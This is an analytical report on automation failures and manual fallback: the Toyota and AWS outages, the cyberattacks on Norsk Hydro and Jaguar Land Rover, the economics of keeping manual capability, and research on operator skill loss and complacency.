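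Tesla's next Model 3 factory, in Shanghai, is better evidence for simplifying a process before automating it. Tesla expected to spend less than half as much per unit of capacity there as at Fremont. It also expected the factory's main shops to be running within a year of starting construction, and attributed this to a "radical simplification" of layout and processes. Tesla's *TSLA Update Letter 2019 2Q* (2019) called the factory the second generation of the Model 3 production process.

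Musk only partly agreed that the manual work was temporary. He told investors that some tasks suit people and others suit machines, and he expected costs to fall as Tesla removed the stations that were poorly suited to robots. In its letter, published the same day, Tesla predicted slightly lower margins in the medium term, partly because of the extra labour. General assembly, not counting components, made up about 3% of the cost of a Model 3, so automating all of it could have saved at most 3%, too little to justify delaying the whole car by six months.

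Machine Design's *Full Automation* (2023) reports that Tesla had still not built the alien dreadnought five years later, although the company claimed that its production lines were more than 75% automated. The timing argument therefore seems right for welding, battery modules and perhaps the lifters. But the technology for soft parts and wiring did not exist in 2018, and waiting a year or two would not have helped.

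### Car assembly in 2026

The steps that Tesla's robots failed at are similar to those still done by hand today. In January 2026 the Hungarian car site Vezess, summarising an article in Automotive News Europe, reported that carmakers had automated every step except installing wiring harnesses and fitting out the interior. This presumably means that each of the other steps is automated in some factory, not that any one factory has automated them all. According to Vezess, to automate the last two, carmakers would have to fundamentally redesign the car's structure and how they plan production.

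Twelve of the 25 largest carmakers are running advanced trials of robotised production, according to Vezess, which does not name them. It also reports that Mercedes-Benz and Hyundai have announced plans to use humanoid robots in their factories. Humanoids might help with interiors, since they could in principle reach into a car body as a person does. But the humanoid in the BMW trial described earlier handled only rigid metal parts, so the trial is little evidence of how well humanoids would handle cables. iDNES.cz, a Czech news site, judged in April 2026 that most humanoid start-ups were still far from a mass market.

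According to the same Vezess article, Gartner and Warburg Research, a German equity research firm, expect the first car factory with only robots on the assembly line to be running by 2030, most likely in the United States or China. The article does not explain how they arrived at that date.

A single plant by 2030 is possible, and much more likely than most of the industry working this way. It is particularly plausible if a carmaker designs a car for it, with wiring in stiff sections that a robot can plug together and an interior installed as a few large modules. But Tesla also designed its car and factory together, and its Model 3 forecasts were wrong by months even when the deadline was only months away. A forecast four years ahead, for steps that no carmaker has yet automated, is very uncertain.

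The promised savings also look high. iDNES.cz cites an estimate that minimising human labour could make cars up to a third cheaper to produce, but adds that this remains to be seen. If final assembly costs other carmakers about the 3% it cost Tesla, nearly all of that saving would have to come from elsewhere, such as parts suppliers.

The forecast also covers only the assembly line. Vezess expects some workers who lose their jobs to end up maintaining the robots, so a car plant could meet the forecast and still depend on people for repairs.

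## Two shutdowns that began in maintenance: Toyota in 2023 and Amazon Web Services in 2025

In August 2023, routine maintenance on a database stopped all 14 of Toyota's plants in Japan. In October 2025, software that maintains address records for Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power, deleted a live record, causing more than 14 hours of disruption. Neither shutdown began with a broken machine, and in both cases the backups failed for the same reason as the systems they were meant to replace. This section includes AWS, which does not run factories, because it relies heavily on software to repair its systems and has published a detailed account of what went wrong.

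### The full disk at Toyota

On Sunday 27 August 2023, Toyota carried out regular maintenance on the servers that process its orders for parts from suppliers. According to Toyota, the work involved deleting and organising data that had built up in the database. The servers ran out of disk space, which caused an error, and the system stopped.

Deleting data can fill a disk because databases usually log each deletion so that they can undo it. Reorganising a table can also mean writing a second copy before removing the first, and a table that takes up 60% of a disk leaves no room for a second copy. Toyota has not said what used up the space, but the cause was likely something like this.

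Toyota had a backup, but it ran on the same system and failed in a similar way, so the company could not switch over. The plants kept working through Monday, presumably on parts they had already ordered. On Tuesday morning, 25 production lines at 12 plants stopped, according to AFP's *Glitch Halts All Toyota Factories in Japan* (2023). The other two plants stopped from the evening shift, bringing the total to 28 lines. The 14 plants made about a third of Toyota's cars worldwide, according to Reuters calculations reported by RTÉ.

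The repair was simple once people had found the cause. On Tuesday, Toyota moved the data to a server with a larger capacity. It restarted 25 lines on Wednesday morning, which it at first described as a temporary measure, and planned to restart the rest in the second shift. The company later reproduced the failure to check its explanation, put countermeasures in place and promised to review its maintenance procedures.

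The same 28 lines had stopped for a day 18 months earlier. Toyota's *Resumption of Operations at Domestic Plants from March 2 (Wed.)* (2022) attributes that shutdown to a system failure at a single supplier, Kojima Industries. An ordering system behaves like a station in series with every line at once. More reliable robots on those lines would not have prevented either shutdown.

### How a shared fault defeats a backup

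As in the earlier example of a spare machine, if two servers each have a 0.01 probability of failing on a given day and their failures are independent, the probability that both fail that day is 0.0001.

Now suppose that a tenth of each server's failures have a cause that stops both. The shared cause then has a probability of 0.001. Each server also has a probability of about 0.009 of failing on its own, so:

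probability that both fail ≈ 0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.00108

This is about once in 925 days, roughly 11 times as often as if all failures were independent. The shared cause accounts for nearly all of these joint failures, even though 90% of each server's failures are still independent.

Adding more servers of the same kind hardly helps. The probability that three servers all fail would be one in a million if they were independent, but with the shared cause it is still about one in a thousand. Removing shared causes helps much more. Reducing the shared fraction of each server's failures from a tenth to a twentieth would lower the probability that two servers fail together from 0.00108 to about 0.0006. For the fault that Toyota suffered, the shared fraction was probably close to one, since a backup normally holds the same data as the original, and Toyota's ran on the same system.

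*Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* (2019), a dissertation, examined servers in Facebook's data centres that each contained two solid-state drives. In one type of server, 27.3% of the drives had failed, meaning they had produced at least one error they could not correct themselves. If drives failed independently, both drives would have failed in about 16% of the servers with at least one failed drive. The actual figure was 42%. (The dissertation compares the 42% with 27.3%, which understates the difference.) Two drives in one server share operating conditions such as temperature and workload, which the dissertation suggests contribute to the failures.

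### How Amazon's automation deleted a live address

The AWS failure started in DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. To reach it, a program looks up DynamoDB's name in the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into numerical addresses. The address belongs to a load balancer, which spreads incoming requests across many servers. Without an address, the program cannot connect, even if the database is working.

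DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of these DNS records in each region, and software keeps them up to date. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes two components of this software. The DNS Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a new plan for dividing traffic among them, and the DNS Enactor applies it. AWS runs three copies of the Enactor in separate locations so that updates continue if one location fails.

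The failure occurred in northern Virginia late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, in the following steps:

1. One Enactor fell behind. The Enactors take turns by means of a lock, and this one failed to get the lock several times in a row. Before starting, it had checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force, but it did not check again.
2. The Planner kept producing newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them to all of DynamoDB's addresses.
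3. The second Enactor then started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
4. At the same moment, the delayed Enactor applied its old plan to DynamoDB's main address in the region, overwriting the newer plan.
5. The clean-up deleted the old plan because of its age, even though that plan was now live. All the numerical addresses behind the main name disappeared.

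Engineers call this kind of timing fault a race condition, because the result depends on which process finishes first.

A new plan should have repaired the damage quickly. In a talk transcribed by machine in Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*, Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, explained why it did not. Whenever an Enactor applies a plan, it also updates a rollback record to point to the previous live plan, so that an operator can undo the change. The two updates form a single transaction, so both succeed or both fail. After the deletion, there was no live plan for the rollback record to point to, and the code could not handle that case. Every new update therefore failed, whichever Enactor attempted it. Having three copies protected AWS against the loss of a building, but all three ran the same program and so shared the flaw.

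Surfing Complexity's *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025) points out that every mechanism involved was meant to make the system more reliable. Each is reasonable by itself. The extra Enactors guard against the loss of one, and the lock makes their work easier to understand. The clean-up keeps the system from running out of records, the transactions prevent half-finished updates, and the rollback record allows quick recovery from a bad plan.

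The fault would also have been difficult to find in advance. After the outage, AWS built a formal model of the system, a mathematical description that lets software check every possible sequence of events. The original design turned out to be correct. Small changes made over the years had introduced the race, so checking the design only at the start would have missed it.

### How the failure spread to servers and load balancers

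Engineers restored DynamoDB's addresses in under three hours, but by then the failure had reached EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers. A program called DropletWorkflow Manager keeps a lease on each physical server and renews the lease every few minutes by checking the server's state. The check needs DynamoDB, so the leases gradually expired while DynamoDB was unreachable. Virtual servers already running stayed healthy, but AWS could not start new ones on a physical server without a lease.

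When DynamoDB came back, the manager tried to renew the expired leases across the region. There were so many that the attempts timed out, and each failed attempt added another to the queue. The manager kept working but made no progress, a state AWS calls "congestive collapse".

Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, show how this can happen with a single server. In their example, the server can handle 10 requests a second on average and receives 9.5. A client that gets no answer within nine seconds retries, up to three times. In a simulation, arrivals jump to 20 a second for 200 seconds and then return to normal, but the queue is still full ten minutes later.

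This happens because the server takes 10 seconds to process 100 waiting requests, longer than the clients wait. By the time the server answers, the client has given up and sent a new request. At worst, clients send each request four times, raising the load from 9.5 to 38 requests a second, so the server cannot catch up. Without retries, its spare capacity of half a request a second would clear a queue of 100 in about 200 seconds. Alvaro and colleagues find that temporarily limiting new requests to 8 a second lets the system recover quickly.

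Failures that persist after their original cause has gone are called metastable. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites an earlier study of 22 such failures at 11 organisations. The study found that retries helped to sustain more than half of them, and it classed at least 4 of 15 major AWS outages in a decade as metastable. Google had a similar problem in October 2019, when retries enlarged a backlog in its network control software and people had to clear stuck projects by hand.

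At AWS, the recovery of the leases left a large backlog for Network Manager, the program that connects new virtual servers to the network. Some new servers therefore started without a working connection. The health checks for AWS's load balancers tested these servers too early, and the results alternated between unhealthy and healthy, so the system kept removing working equipment and putting it back. This extra activity slowed the health checks, which triggered an automatic failover that took more capacity out of service. Some of the remaining load balancers could not carry the traffic.

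While replacement servers were hard to start, health-check failures also caused AWS to shut down some of the servers behind Lambda, a service that runs customers' code. Redshift, a data analysis service, automatically replaces servers when credentials expire. With few new servers available, these replacements got stuck and left some customers' clusters unusable until the early morning of 21 October.

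| Pacific time, 19–20 October 2025 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 11:48 pm | The clean-up deletes DynamoDB's live plan |
| 12:38 am | Engineers identify the DNS records as the cause |
| 1:15 am | Temporary fixes reconnect some internal services and repair tools |
| 2:25 am | Engineers restore the records, and customers reconnect over the next 15 minutes |
| 4:14 am | Engineers limit new work and begin restarting the lease managers |
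| 5:28 am | All physical servers have leases again, and the network backlog begins |
| 5:38 am | AWS finishes switching off the DNS automation in every region |
| 9:36 am | Engineers switch off automatic failover for the load balancers |
| 10:36 am | New virtual servers start normally again |
| 1:50 pm | EC2 recovers fully |
| 2:20 pm | The main disruption ends |

DynamoDB itself was unreachable for just under three of the disruption's 14 and a half hours. For the other 80% of that time, systems were still failing to recover from a fault that people had already fixed.

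### What people did by hand

Automation made the first diagnosis harder. The team responsible for the fault had hundreds of alarms of its own, and the engineers needed 15 minutes to find the one that pointed directly at the cause. The plans had long, machine-generated identifiers instead of readable names, which slowed down people reading them in the middle of the night. AWS had rehearsed for updates stopping, but many of its repair tools worked through the Enactor, the component that had broken. The engineers repaired some of these tools first because that made the rest of the work quicker.

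Amazon's engineers solved the problems with both the lease managers and the load balancers by making the automation do less. They had no established procedure for the lease managers. After trying several other measures, they limited incoming work and restarted selected machines, which emptied the queues. Alvaro and colleagues propose a similar remedy. For the load balancers, the engineers switched off the automatic failover, and the healthy equipment it had removed went back into service.

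AWS also switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide. All its regions had the same design, so the same race could have happened in any of them. Engineers had a tested fix by 22 October, deployed it in the first region by 24 October and had the automation running again everywhere by 28 October. AWS used Amazon Q, its AI assistant, to search the logs and compare the code with the formal model. The assistant saved time, but it also flagged an effect of the failure when engineers were looking for the cause, so they still had to judge its findings.

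AWS promised three other changes:

- a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail
- tests of how the lease managers recover after an outage
- a limit on incoming work for Network Manager that depends on the length of its queue

### How often the automation is right

The case for this automation is strong, partly because people could not do the same work by hand. If a region has 200,000 DNS records and a person takes half a minute to update each one, a single round of updates would take about 1,670 hours, or more than 200 eight-hour shifts. Even with only one mistake per 10,000 updates, each round would leave about 20 wrong records. Only the number of records is based on a real, approximate figure. The rest are assumptions, but the conclusion does not depend much on their exact values.

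The outage lasted just under three hours, or 0.03% of a year. If nothing else had gone wrong that year, DynamoDB in northern Virginia would have been available about 99.97% of the time. The hypothetical factory stations described earlier, which run 500 hours between failures and take two hours to repair, are each available only 99.6% of the time.

Facebook has published figures for automatic repair itself. *Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* covers one month of 2018, in which software dealt with faults in three kinds of network equipment:

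| Equipment | Share of failures fixed by software | Average wait | Average repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rack switches, which connect servers | 99.7% | 1 day | 2.9 seconds |
| Fabric switches, which connect racks | 99.5% | 3 days | 4.5 seconds |
| Core devices, which connect data centres | 75% | 4 minutes | 30.1 seconds |

People had to handle only about one in 300 rack-switch failures but one in four core-device failures, mainly because many core devices run other companies' software, which is incompatible with automatic repair. Software handled the rest. Repairing a rack switch took three seconds of work, but the MTTR was about a day because Facebook deliberately makes these lower-priority repairs wait.

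In half of all the repairs, the software turned a port off and on again. In another 8.5%, it collected details and passed the fault to a technician, so if the dissertation counts those as fixed, the software's real success rate is lower than reported. There is also no matching figure for technicians working on the same faults. The data show that software is fast and clears most simple faults, but not that it makes fewer mistakes than people would.

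A success rate also counts every failure equally, even though some failures can do far more damage than others. Software that repairs 100,000 faults a year, and saves two hours of one server's time with each repair, would save 200,000 server-hours a year. If it also caused one cascade a year that stopped 20,000 servers for 15 hours, 300,000 server-hours would be lost, and the company would be better off without the software. Halving the frequency of cascades would reduce the yearly loss to 150,000 server-hours, while limiting each cascade to a tenth of the servers would reduce it to 30,000. With numbers like these, it makes sense to keep the automation and limit how much it can damage at once.

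### Limits on what automation may change at once

An outage at Google on 2 June 2019 also began in maintenance. According to Google Cloud (2019), its automation was stopping the jobs at one location to prepare for maintenance there. Because of two configuration mistakes and a software bug, it also stopped the jobs that controlled Google's network at several other locations. The network ran without them for a few minutes and then lost much of its capacity in parts of the United States.

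Google's engineers received an alert within two minutes. But the congestion also disrupted their tools, and they needed more than an hour to find the cause and halt the automation. They then had to rebuild configuration data that had disappeared along with the jobs. Full service returned after nearly four and a half hours. Google kept the maintenance automation off until it could no longer stop jobs in several places at once. Google also planned to make the software that runs the jobs reject requests to do this "regardless of origin". This protects better than fixing the one bug, because it also works against bugs that nobody has found yet.

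The staged rollout described earlier for robot software also suits other automated changes. AWS deployed its fix to one region first. In the longer term, it is dividing DynamoDB into isolated copies called cells, each with its own DNS management, so that a bad update would reach only one cell. Howard warned that this makes the system more complex, and that complex systems tend to fail more often. A company may therefore have more small outages but fewer large ones. Toyota could have staged its change by cleaning up the database on one server and leaving the backup untouched until that server had run normally for a while.

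AWS is also considering a slow lane for routine changes, which could take hours, and a fast lane for emergencies. Most of the Planner's plans were for routine changes in capacity or traffic, and Howard thinks the race would never have appeared with fewer plans. However, engineers could not be sure that a fast lane would work if they rarely used it.

**Limits on removal.** Suppose ten load balancers each run at 70% of their capacity. If automation removes three, the other seven run at 100%. If it removes a fourth, the remaining six are overloaded, and the automation may respond to their failures by removing them too. A safe limit is therefore the share of spare capacity, here 30%. AWS already had a weaker rule in its DNS service. *How Amazon Route 53 averts failover problems* explains that if every address fails its health check, the service treats them all as healthy. A limit on removal takes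 effect earlier, before everything appears to have failed. The DNS rule could not have saved DynamoDB's main address, because the clean-up had deleted the records and left nothing to treat as healthy. Both rules sometimes keep faulty equipment in service, but that is usually better than having none.

A backup in another building protects against fire and power cuts, but not against a full disk if both copies hold the same data on disks of the same size, or against a bug if both run the same program. A backup can also start correctly and fail afterwards. During the AWS outage, the customer support website moved to another region as planned, but a system that supplies account information then began to return invalid answers, and the website locked out legitimate customers. AWS had prepared for that system failing to respond, but not for it returning invalid answers.

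AWS's *REL11-BP02 Fail over to healthy resources* advises customers to write down each recovery step, identify which steps may be manual and rehearse the whole procedure. The October outage suggests that they should also rehearse without the tools they expect to use. AWS's engineers had practised for stalled updates, but with tools that needed a working Enactor.

People also need time to carry out a manual repair, so it matters how long a system can keep working without its automation. Google's network lasted a few minutes without its control software, and Google planned to extend this. Toyota's plants lasted less than a day without the ordering system. AWS was able to leave its DNS automation off for four to eight days, depending on the region, because it normally installs new capacity well before it needs it. Howard recommends designing systems so that an error freezes them in their last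 working state. For a car plant, this would mean keeping enough parts in stock to continue production while people repair the ordering system, which would take up floor space and money that just-in-time delivery saves.

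## Working by hand after the computers stop: Norsk Hydro in 2019 and Jaguar Land Rover in 2025

Cyberattacks caused both computer shutdowns, and neither company was fully automated. In March 2019, an attack disrupted computer systems across Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer. In late August 2025, hackers broke into the systems of Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), a British carmaker owned by India's Tata Group. Hydro kept most of its plants running, partly by hand, while JLR's British plants built no cars for about five weeks.

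Both companies still had many workers who knew their plants, so these cases show manual fallback under fairly good conditions. A lights-out factory would have far fewer people who could take over the work.

### How Norsk Hydro kept producing

The attack on 19 March affected Hydro's entire global organisation, according to Hydro's *First quarter 2019 Report* (2019). Two days later, Hydro said that its energy business and its bauxite and alumina business were running normally. Its smelters were also running normally, but with more manual work than usual, and its rolling mills were running normally with only a few exceptions. The fifth business area, Extruded Solutions, makes profiles and tubes by pushing heated aluminium through shaped dies. It was running at about half its normal capacity and using stock to keep delivering to customers.

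Hydro then published output figures almost daily, in notices such as *Update on cyber attack March 26*, *Update on cyber attack March 27* and *Update on cyber attack March 28*. Building Systems, one of the four units in Extruded Solutions, recovered last.

| Date in 2019 | Other three extrusion units | Building Systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 21 March | about 50% for all four units together | no separate figure |
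| 26 March | 70–80% | almost at a standstill |
| 27 March | approaching normal | about 20% |
| 28 March | 80–85% | 40–50% |

By 5 April most operations were back to normal or nearly so, according to Hydro's *Update on cyber attack April 5* (2019). If Extruded Solutions ran at 50% for the first week, 75% for the next two days and a little over 80% until 4 April, it would have lost about five and a half days of output in 17 days. A complete stop would have lost all 17. Sales figures are roughly consistent with this estimate. Extruded Solutions sold 29,000 tonnes less in the first quarter than a year earlier, or about seven days of normal sales, though weaker demand may explain some of the drop. Sales of rolled products hardly changed.

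In its updates, Hydro said little about how people did the work. It mentioned "manual operations" and showed photographs from extrusion plants in Ornago, Italy, and Portland, Oregon, but did not say whether staff used printed orders or whether retired workers came back. Paper would have been a natural method, because the operator of an extrusion press needs to know the die, alloy, temperature, speed, and the lengths and quantity ordered, which fit on a sheet or two. Argus Media's *Outage at Hydro Norwegian aluminium plant* reports that Extruded Solutions still relied on many workarounds when its output was close to normal.

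Office work took longer to recover than production. In early April Hydro still had delays in reporting, billing and invoicing, and it published its first-quarter results five weeks late, according to Reuters (2019). Hydro's *Operational and market update, first quarter 2019* (2019) put the first-quarter cost of the attack at NOK 400–450 million, which the company later cut to NOK 300–350 million. It expected another NOK 200–250 million in the second quarter. Hydro's *Fourth quarter 2019 firm response in weak markets* gives a full-year cost of NOK 650–750 million, or about $70–80 million. That leaves roughly NOK 150 million for the second half, long after production had recovered. Insurers covered NOK 220 million that year, about a third of the total, based on the two payments that Reinsurance News lists.

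### Why Jaguar Land Rover stopped completely

Early on Monday 1 September 2025, JLR emailed staff at its Halewood plant, near Liverpool, to tell them not to come to work, according to The Record's *Jaguar Land Rover ‘severely disrupted’ by cybersecurity incident*. Three weeks later the company still could not build cars at any of its factories worldwide, according to Autocar's *JLR still unable to restart production as MPs call for government help*. JLR had hoped to restart on 24 September but extended the pause to 1 October, as it announced in its *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025). Limited production began around 8 October, and output returned to normal in mid-November.

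A group calling itself Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters claimed the attack. Investigators now suspect Russian involvement, according to The Star's *A US$2.5bil whodunit* (2026).

JLR itself shut down many of its systems to stop the intruders from spreading further through its network, according to TechRadar's *It would be better to have a framework*. Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *JLR Cyberattack* adds that JLR had no way to isolate individual plants or functions, so most operations had to stop at once. If this is right, the shared network was a common cause of failure for every plant, much as the ordering system was at Toyota. JLR has not confirmed it, and has released fewer technical details than companies usually do after such an attack.

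JLR has not explained why people could not build cars from paper orders while the network was shut down, but the likely reason is the number of different parts. Cars with different engines, seats and wiring follow one another down the same line, and each part has to reach the right station as its car arrives. Suppose 200 parts of each car depend on the customer's order, and a clerk needs 20 seconds to look up and call for each one. At JLR's normal rate of about 1,000 cars a day, this would take about 1,100 hours of work a day, or about 140 clerks working eight-hour shifts. JLR had enough people for that, but if the clerks got one part in 1,000 wrong, 18% of the cars would have at least one wrong part. The clerks would also need an up-to-date list of orders and part codes, which was probably on the computers that JLR had switched off.

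Finished cars were also a problem. The shutdown began on the day new British number plates came out, one of the busiest sales days of the year, and dealers could not register or deliver cars. The headline of Insurance Business' *We don't know where 40,000 new cars are* attributes that admission to JLR. Building cars by hand would have added to the stock that JLR could not track or sell.

### How the stop spread to suppliers

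JLR buys directly from nearly 1,000 suppliers, which in turn buy from thousands more. These firms could lose work without having a computer fault of their own. This was a cascade in the sense used earlier. The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), a non-profit body that assesses cyber incidents in Britain, contrasts it with the CrowdStrike software failure, which disrupted thousands of firms at once.

A stock of parts keeps a carmaker running when a supplier fails, but it does little for a supplier when the carmaker stops, because the supplier cannot sell the parts. The supplier needs cash. Normally, some would still be coming in, because customers pay weeks after delivery. If JLR paid after 60 days, for example, payments for July and August deliveries would have continued through September and October, enough to carry many suppliers through a five-week stop.

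The attack also disrupted JLR's invoicing, so suppliers that had lost new orders had to wait for money they had already earned. This probably explains the order in which JLR restarted its operations. JLR's *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025) of 25 September reported that the company had increased its invoice-processing capacity and was clearing the payment backlog, and that its global parts warehouse was returning to full operation. JLR did not announce until 29 September, in another *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025), that some manufacturing would resume in the coming days.

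By then, some small suppliers had warned that they would run out of cash within a week, according to Sakshi Post's *UK pledges 1.5 billion pounds loan guarantee for Jaguar Land Rover*. One supplier reportedly dismissed 40 people, almost half its staff, and another took out a personally backed loan. Others cut employees' pay or banked their hours to be worked later.

### The £1.9 billion estimate and the government's response

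The Cyber Monitoring Centre estimated that the attack on JLR cost the British economy £1.9 billion (range £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion) and affected more than 5,000 organisations. JLR bore more than half of the cost, according to the BBC's *JLR hack is costliest cyber attack in UK history, say analysts*. The estimate comes from a model based on public data and interviews, and it excludes losses outside Britain and any ransom.

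The slow restart may have mattered as much as the shutdown. In the model, JLR loses £108 million in fixed costs and profit for each week without production, or £540 million over five weeks. Output then rises in a straight line from 8 October until early January, and JLR loses nearly £700 million more, equivalent to about six more weeks without production. But output was actually back to normal by mid-November. By the same method, that faster recovery would have cost JLR only about £300 million, so the centre probably overestimated this part of the loss, even before counting any saving for suppliers.

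JLR's accounts confirm that the damage was large but do not separate it fully from the effects of other problems. In the quarter to September, the company lost £485 million before tax and exceptional items and booked a further £196 million in costs from the attack, according to ComplexDiscovery. US tariffs and the end of older Jaguar models also reduced its sales.

Government officials heard from suppliers on 19 September at a meeting of the Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders, according to SystemTek's *Joint statement on UK government-industry supplier meeting regarding Jaguar Land Rover* (2025). About a week later the government guaranteed a £1.5 billion commercial loan to JLR, repayable over five years, to give it enough cash to support its suppliers. The state would pay only if JLR defaulted, so the guarantee was much cheaper for taxpayers than a £1.5 billion grant. But the money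 went to JLR first, and a supplier with enough cash for a week could not wait long for its share.

Ciaran Martin, who chairs the Cyber Monitoring Centre's technical committee, called the guarantee an "unfortunate precedent" because the government had no clear criteria for giving it. He wanted a framework that would apply to later cases too. Such a framework could also require companies to prepare. JLR had reportedly not finalised a cyber insurance policy before the attack, and a carmaker that expects a rescue has less reason to buy insurance or maintain a manual fallback.

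### What made the difference

Hydro's loss was about 0.4% of its revenue in the previous year. JLR's share of the estimated British loss, if it was around £950 million, was about 3.3% of the £29 billion implied by the figures in Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover profit slumps after cyber attack*. (The first figure is a company's own estimate and the second comes from an outside model, so the comparison is rough.)

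| | Norsk Hydro | Jaguar Land Rover | How well established |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Process | Metal, sheet and profiles, mostly with few parts per product | Cars, each with a large number of parts | Documented |
| Software to sequence parts | Probably little needed, except in Building Systems | Connected systems for scheduling and supplier orders | Inferred for Hydro, press analysis for JLR |
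| Paper or offline records | Probably enough to restart many plants | Probably not enough to build cars | Inferred |
| People who knew a manual method | Staff worked by hand at many sites | Staff stayed at home | Documented, but JLR's staff may have known one |
| Stock and suppliers | Deliveries from stock | Suppliers short of orders and cash | Documented |

The type of process seems to have mattered most. The best evidence is the difference between Hydro's units, which had the same owner and suffered the same attack. Bulk production continued, extrusion halved, and Building Systems nearly stopped. Building Systems makes parts for windows, doors and façades, so it presumably has to match many different parts to each order, as a carmaker does. It made up only about 5% of the tonnage Extruded Solutions sold. If most of Hydro had worked like Building Systems, its recovery might have looked more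 like JLR's.

Another possible explanation is that the attackers damaged some of Hydro's units more than others. Hydro has not published enough detail to rule this out. JLR's decision to shut down its systems also makes the comparison harder, because even a carmaker with perfect paper records might keep its lines off while investigators check whether intruders have reached the computers that control the machines.

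### When a manual fallback pays for itself

A manual fallback costs money every year and is useful only in the rare year when the computers stop. It makes financial sense if:

annual cost < yearly probability of a long stop × days of output saved × loss per day

Take a carmaker of JLR's size. At £108 million a week, each working day without production costs £21.6 million. Assume that a stop lasts 25 working days and has a 3% chance of happening in any year. Assume also that people need five days to set up the manual method and can then build cars at 20% of the normal rate for the other 20 days. This saves four days of output, and the expected benefit is:

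0.03 × 4 × £21.6 million = £2.6 million a year

The costs below are also assumptions.

| Part of the fallback | Annual cost |
| --- | --- |
| 40 people who keep offline records of orders, parts and settings, at £60,000 each | £2.4 million |
| Two days of drills for 1,000 workers, at £250 a day each | £0.5 million |
| £20 million of spare stock, at 8% a year | £1.6 million |
| Slower processes that people can still do by hand | £1.5 million |
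| Total | £6.0 million |

On these figures, the fallback costs the company more than twice what it saves. To break even, either the probability of a long stop would have to be about 7% a year, or one every 14 years, or people working by hand would have to reach about 46% of normal output. Hydro's extrusion business was at about 50% within two days, so a similar fallback could easily pay for itself at a plant like that. For a car plant, 46% by hand looks very optimistic.

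The result also depends on who bears the loss. If the carmaker bears just over half of it, as JLR did in the Cyber Monitoring Centre's estimate, the benefit to the whole economy is nearly twice the carmaker's own, at about £5 million a year, which is close to the £6 million cost. A fallback can therefore be nearly worthwhile for the country but look like a clear waste to the company paying for it, which is an argument for making some preparation a condition of government help.

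If the whole company held a drill on a working day and built cars at 20% of the normal rate, it would lose about £17 million of output, or nearly seven years of expected benefit. Practising on one line during a planned shutdown would be much cheaper.

Carmakers may get more from measures that shorten the stop. If separate networks for each plant and clean offline copies of the ordering data saved 10 working days, they would be worth about £6.5 million a year on the same assumptions. For comparison, JLR's five-year contract with Tata Consultancy Services for IT and cybersecurity was worth £800 million, or £160 million a year, according to Motor Finance Online. Paying suppliers by hand should be cheaper still. A company could keep an offline list of suppliers and their bank details, pay each one its recent monthly average during a stop, and correct the amounts later. Suppliers would get the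 cash they were due, although this would not produce any cars.

Full automation makes a manual fallback much harder to justify. In the example, drills are the only cost because the 1,000 workers are already on the payroll. A lights-out factory would have to employ people solely as a fallback. Employing 500 at £50,000 each would cost £25 million a year, while the expected benefit would be only about £13 million a year, even if they could restore full output on the sixth day. Such a factory would probably do better to spend the money on isolating its systems and restoring them quickly, unless long stops were much more likely than 3% a year.

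The example also favours the fallback by assuming that workers can still do the job by hand after practising for only two days a year.

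## What experiments show about skill loss under automation

Two days of practice a year may not be enough to keep people ready to take over from machines. Automation can leave them unprepared because they lose a skill, never learn it, or have it but fail to notice that the machine has gone wrong. Refresher training mainly helps with the first problem.

### Bainbridge's argument

The classic account of the problem is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who wrote mainly about process plants such as chemical works. She argues that designers who consider operators unreliable automate as much as possible and leave people the tasks that nobody knows how to automate. In practice, those tasks are watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

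Operators who take over from an automated system need manual skills, which fade without use. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new setting with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overcorrects and the output swings around the target. After years of only watching, an experienced operator may perform like a beginner and may not know whether a fault or their own adjustments are causing the swings. Yet operators need more skill than usual when they take over, because they do so only when something is already wrong.

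Taking over manually also requires knowledge of the process, which people gain by acting on a plant and seeing the results. The first supervisors of an automated plant had often run it by hand before, but their successors had not. It is unclear whether Norsk Hydro could fall back on manual work again a generation later. Even a skilled person needs time to catch up. Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. A FANUC engineer who gets an alarm by phone at three in the morning has not had that time to prepare.

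Even highly motivated people cannot stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens, so an automatic alarm has to monitor it, and then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated plants may need to spend the most on training, because their operators get the least practice. She bases her argument on earlier studies and did not run an experiment to test it.

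### Complacency

Complacency means checking a system less when it is usually right. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the research and traced complacency mainly to how people divide their attention. Complacency appears when people have other work to do at the same time. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not remove it.

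In one experiment, people steered a simulated aircraft by hand while an automatic system dealt with engine faults and occasionally missed one. When the system's reliability stayed constant, people caught about 33% of the faults it missed. When its reliability alternated between high and low, they caught about 82%. People who had no other task caught nearly all of them. An engineer who looks after several production lines is in the same position as the people whose system had constant reliability, and is likely to check the lines less well as they run better. Making the machine fail more often would not be a sensible remedy because, as Bainbridge points out, operators would stop trusting it.

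People can also intervene too often. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025) reviews 52 papers on how people work with automation. It reports that higher levels of automation reduce workload but make people more likely to miss a failure. But in one laboratory experiment it cites, people whose automation was far better than they were felt they contributed too little and intervened more often than they needed to.

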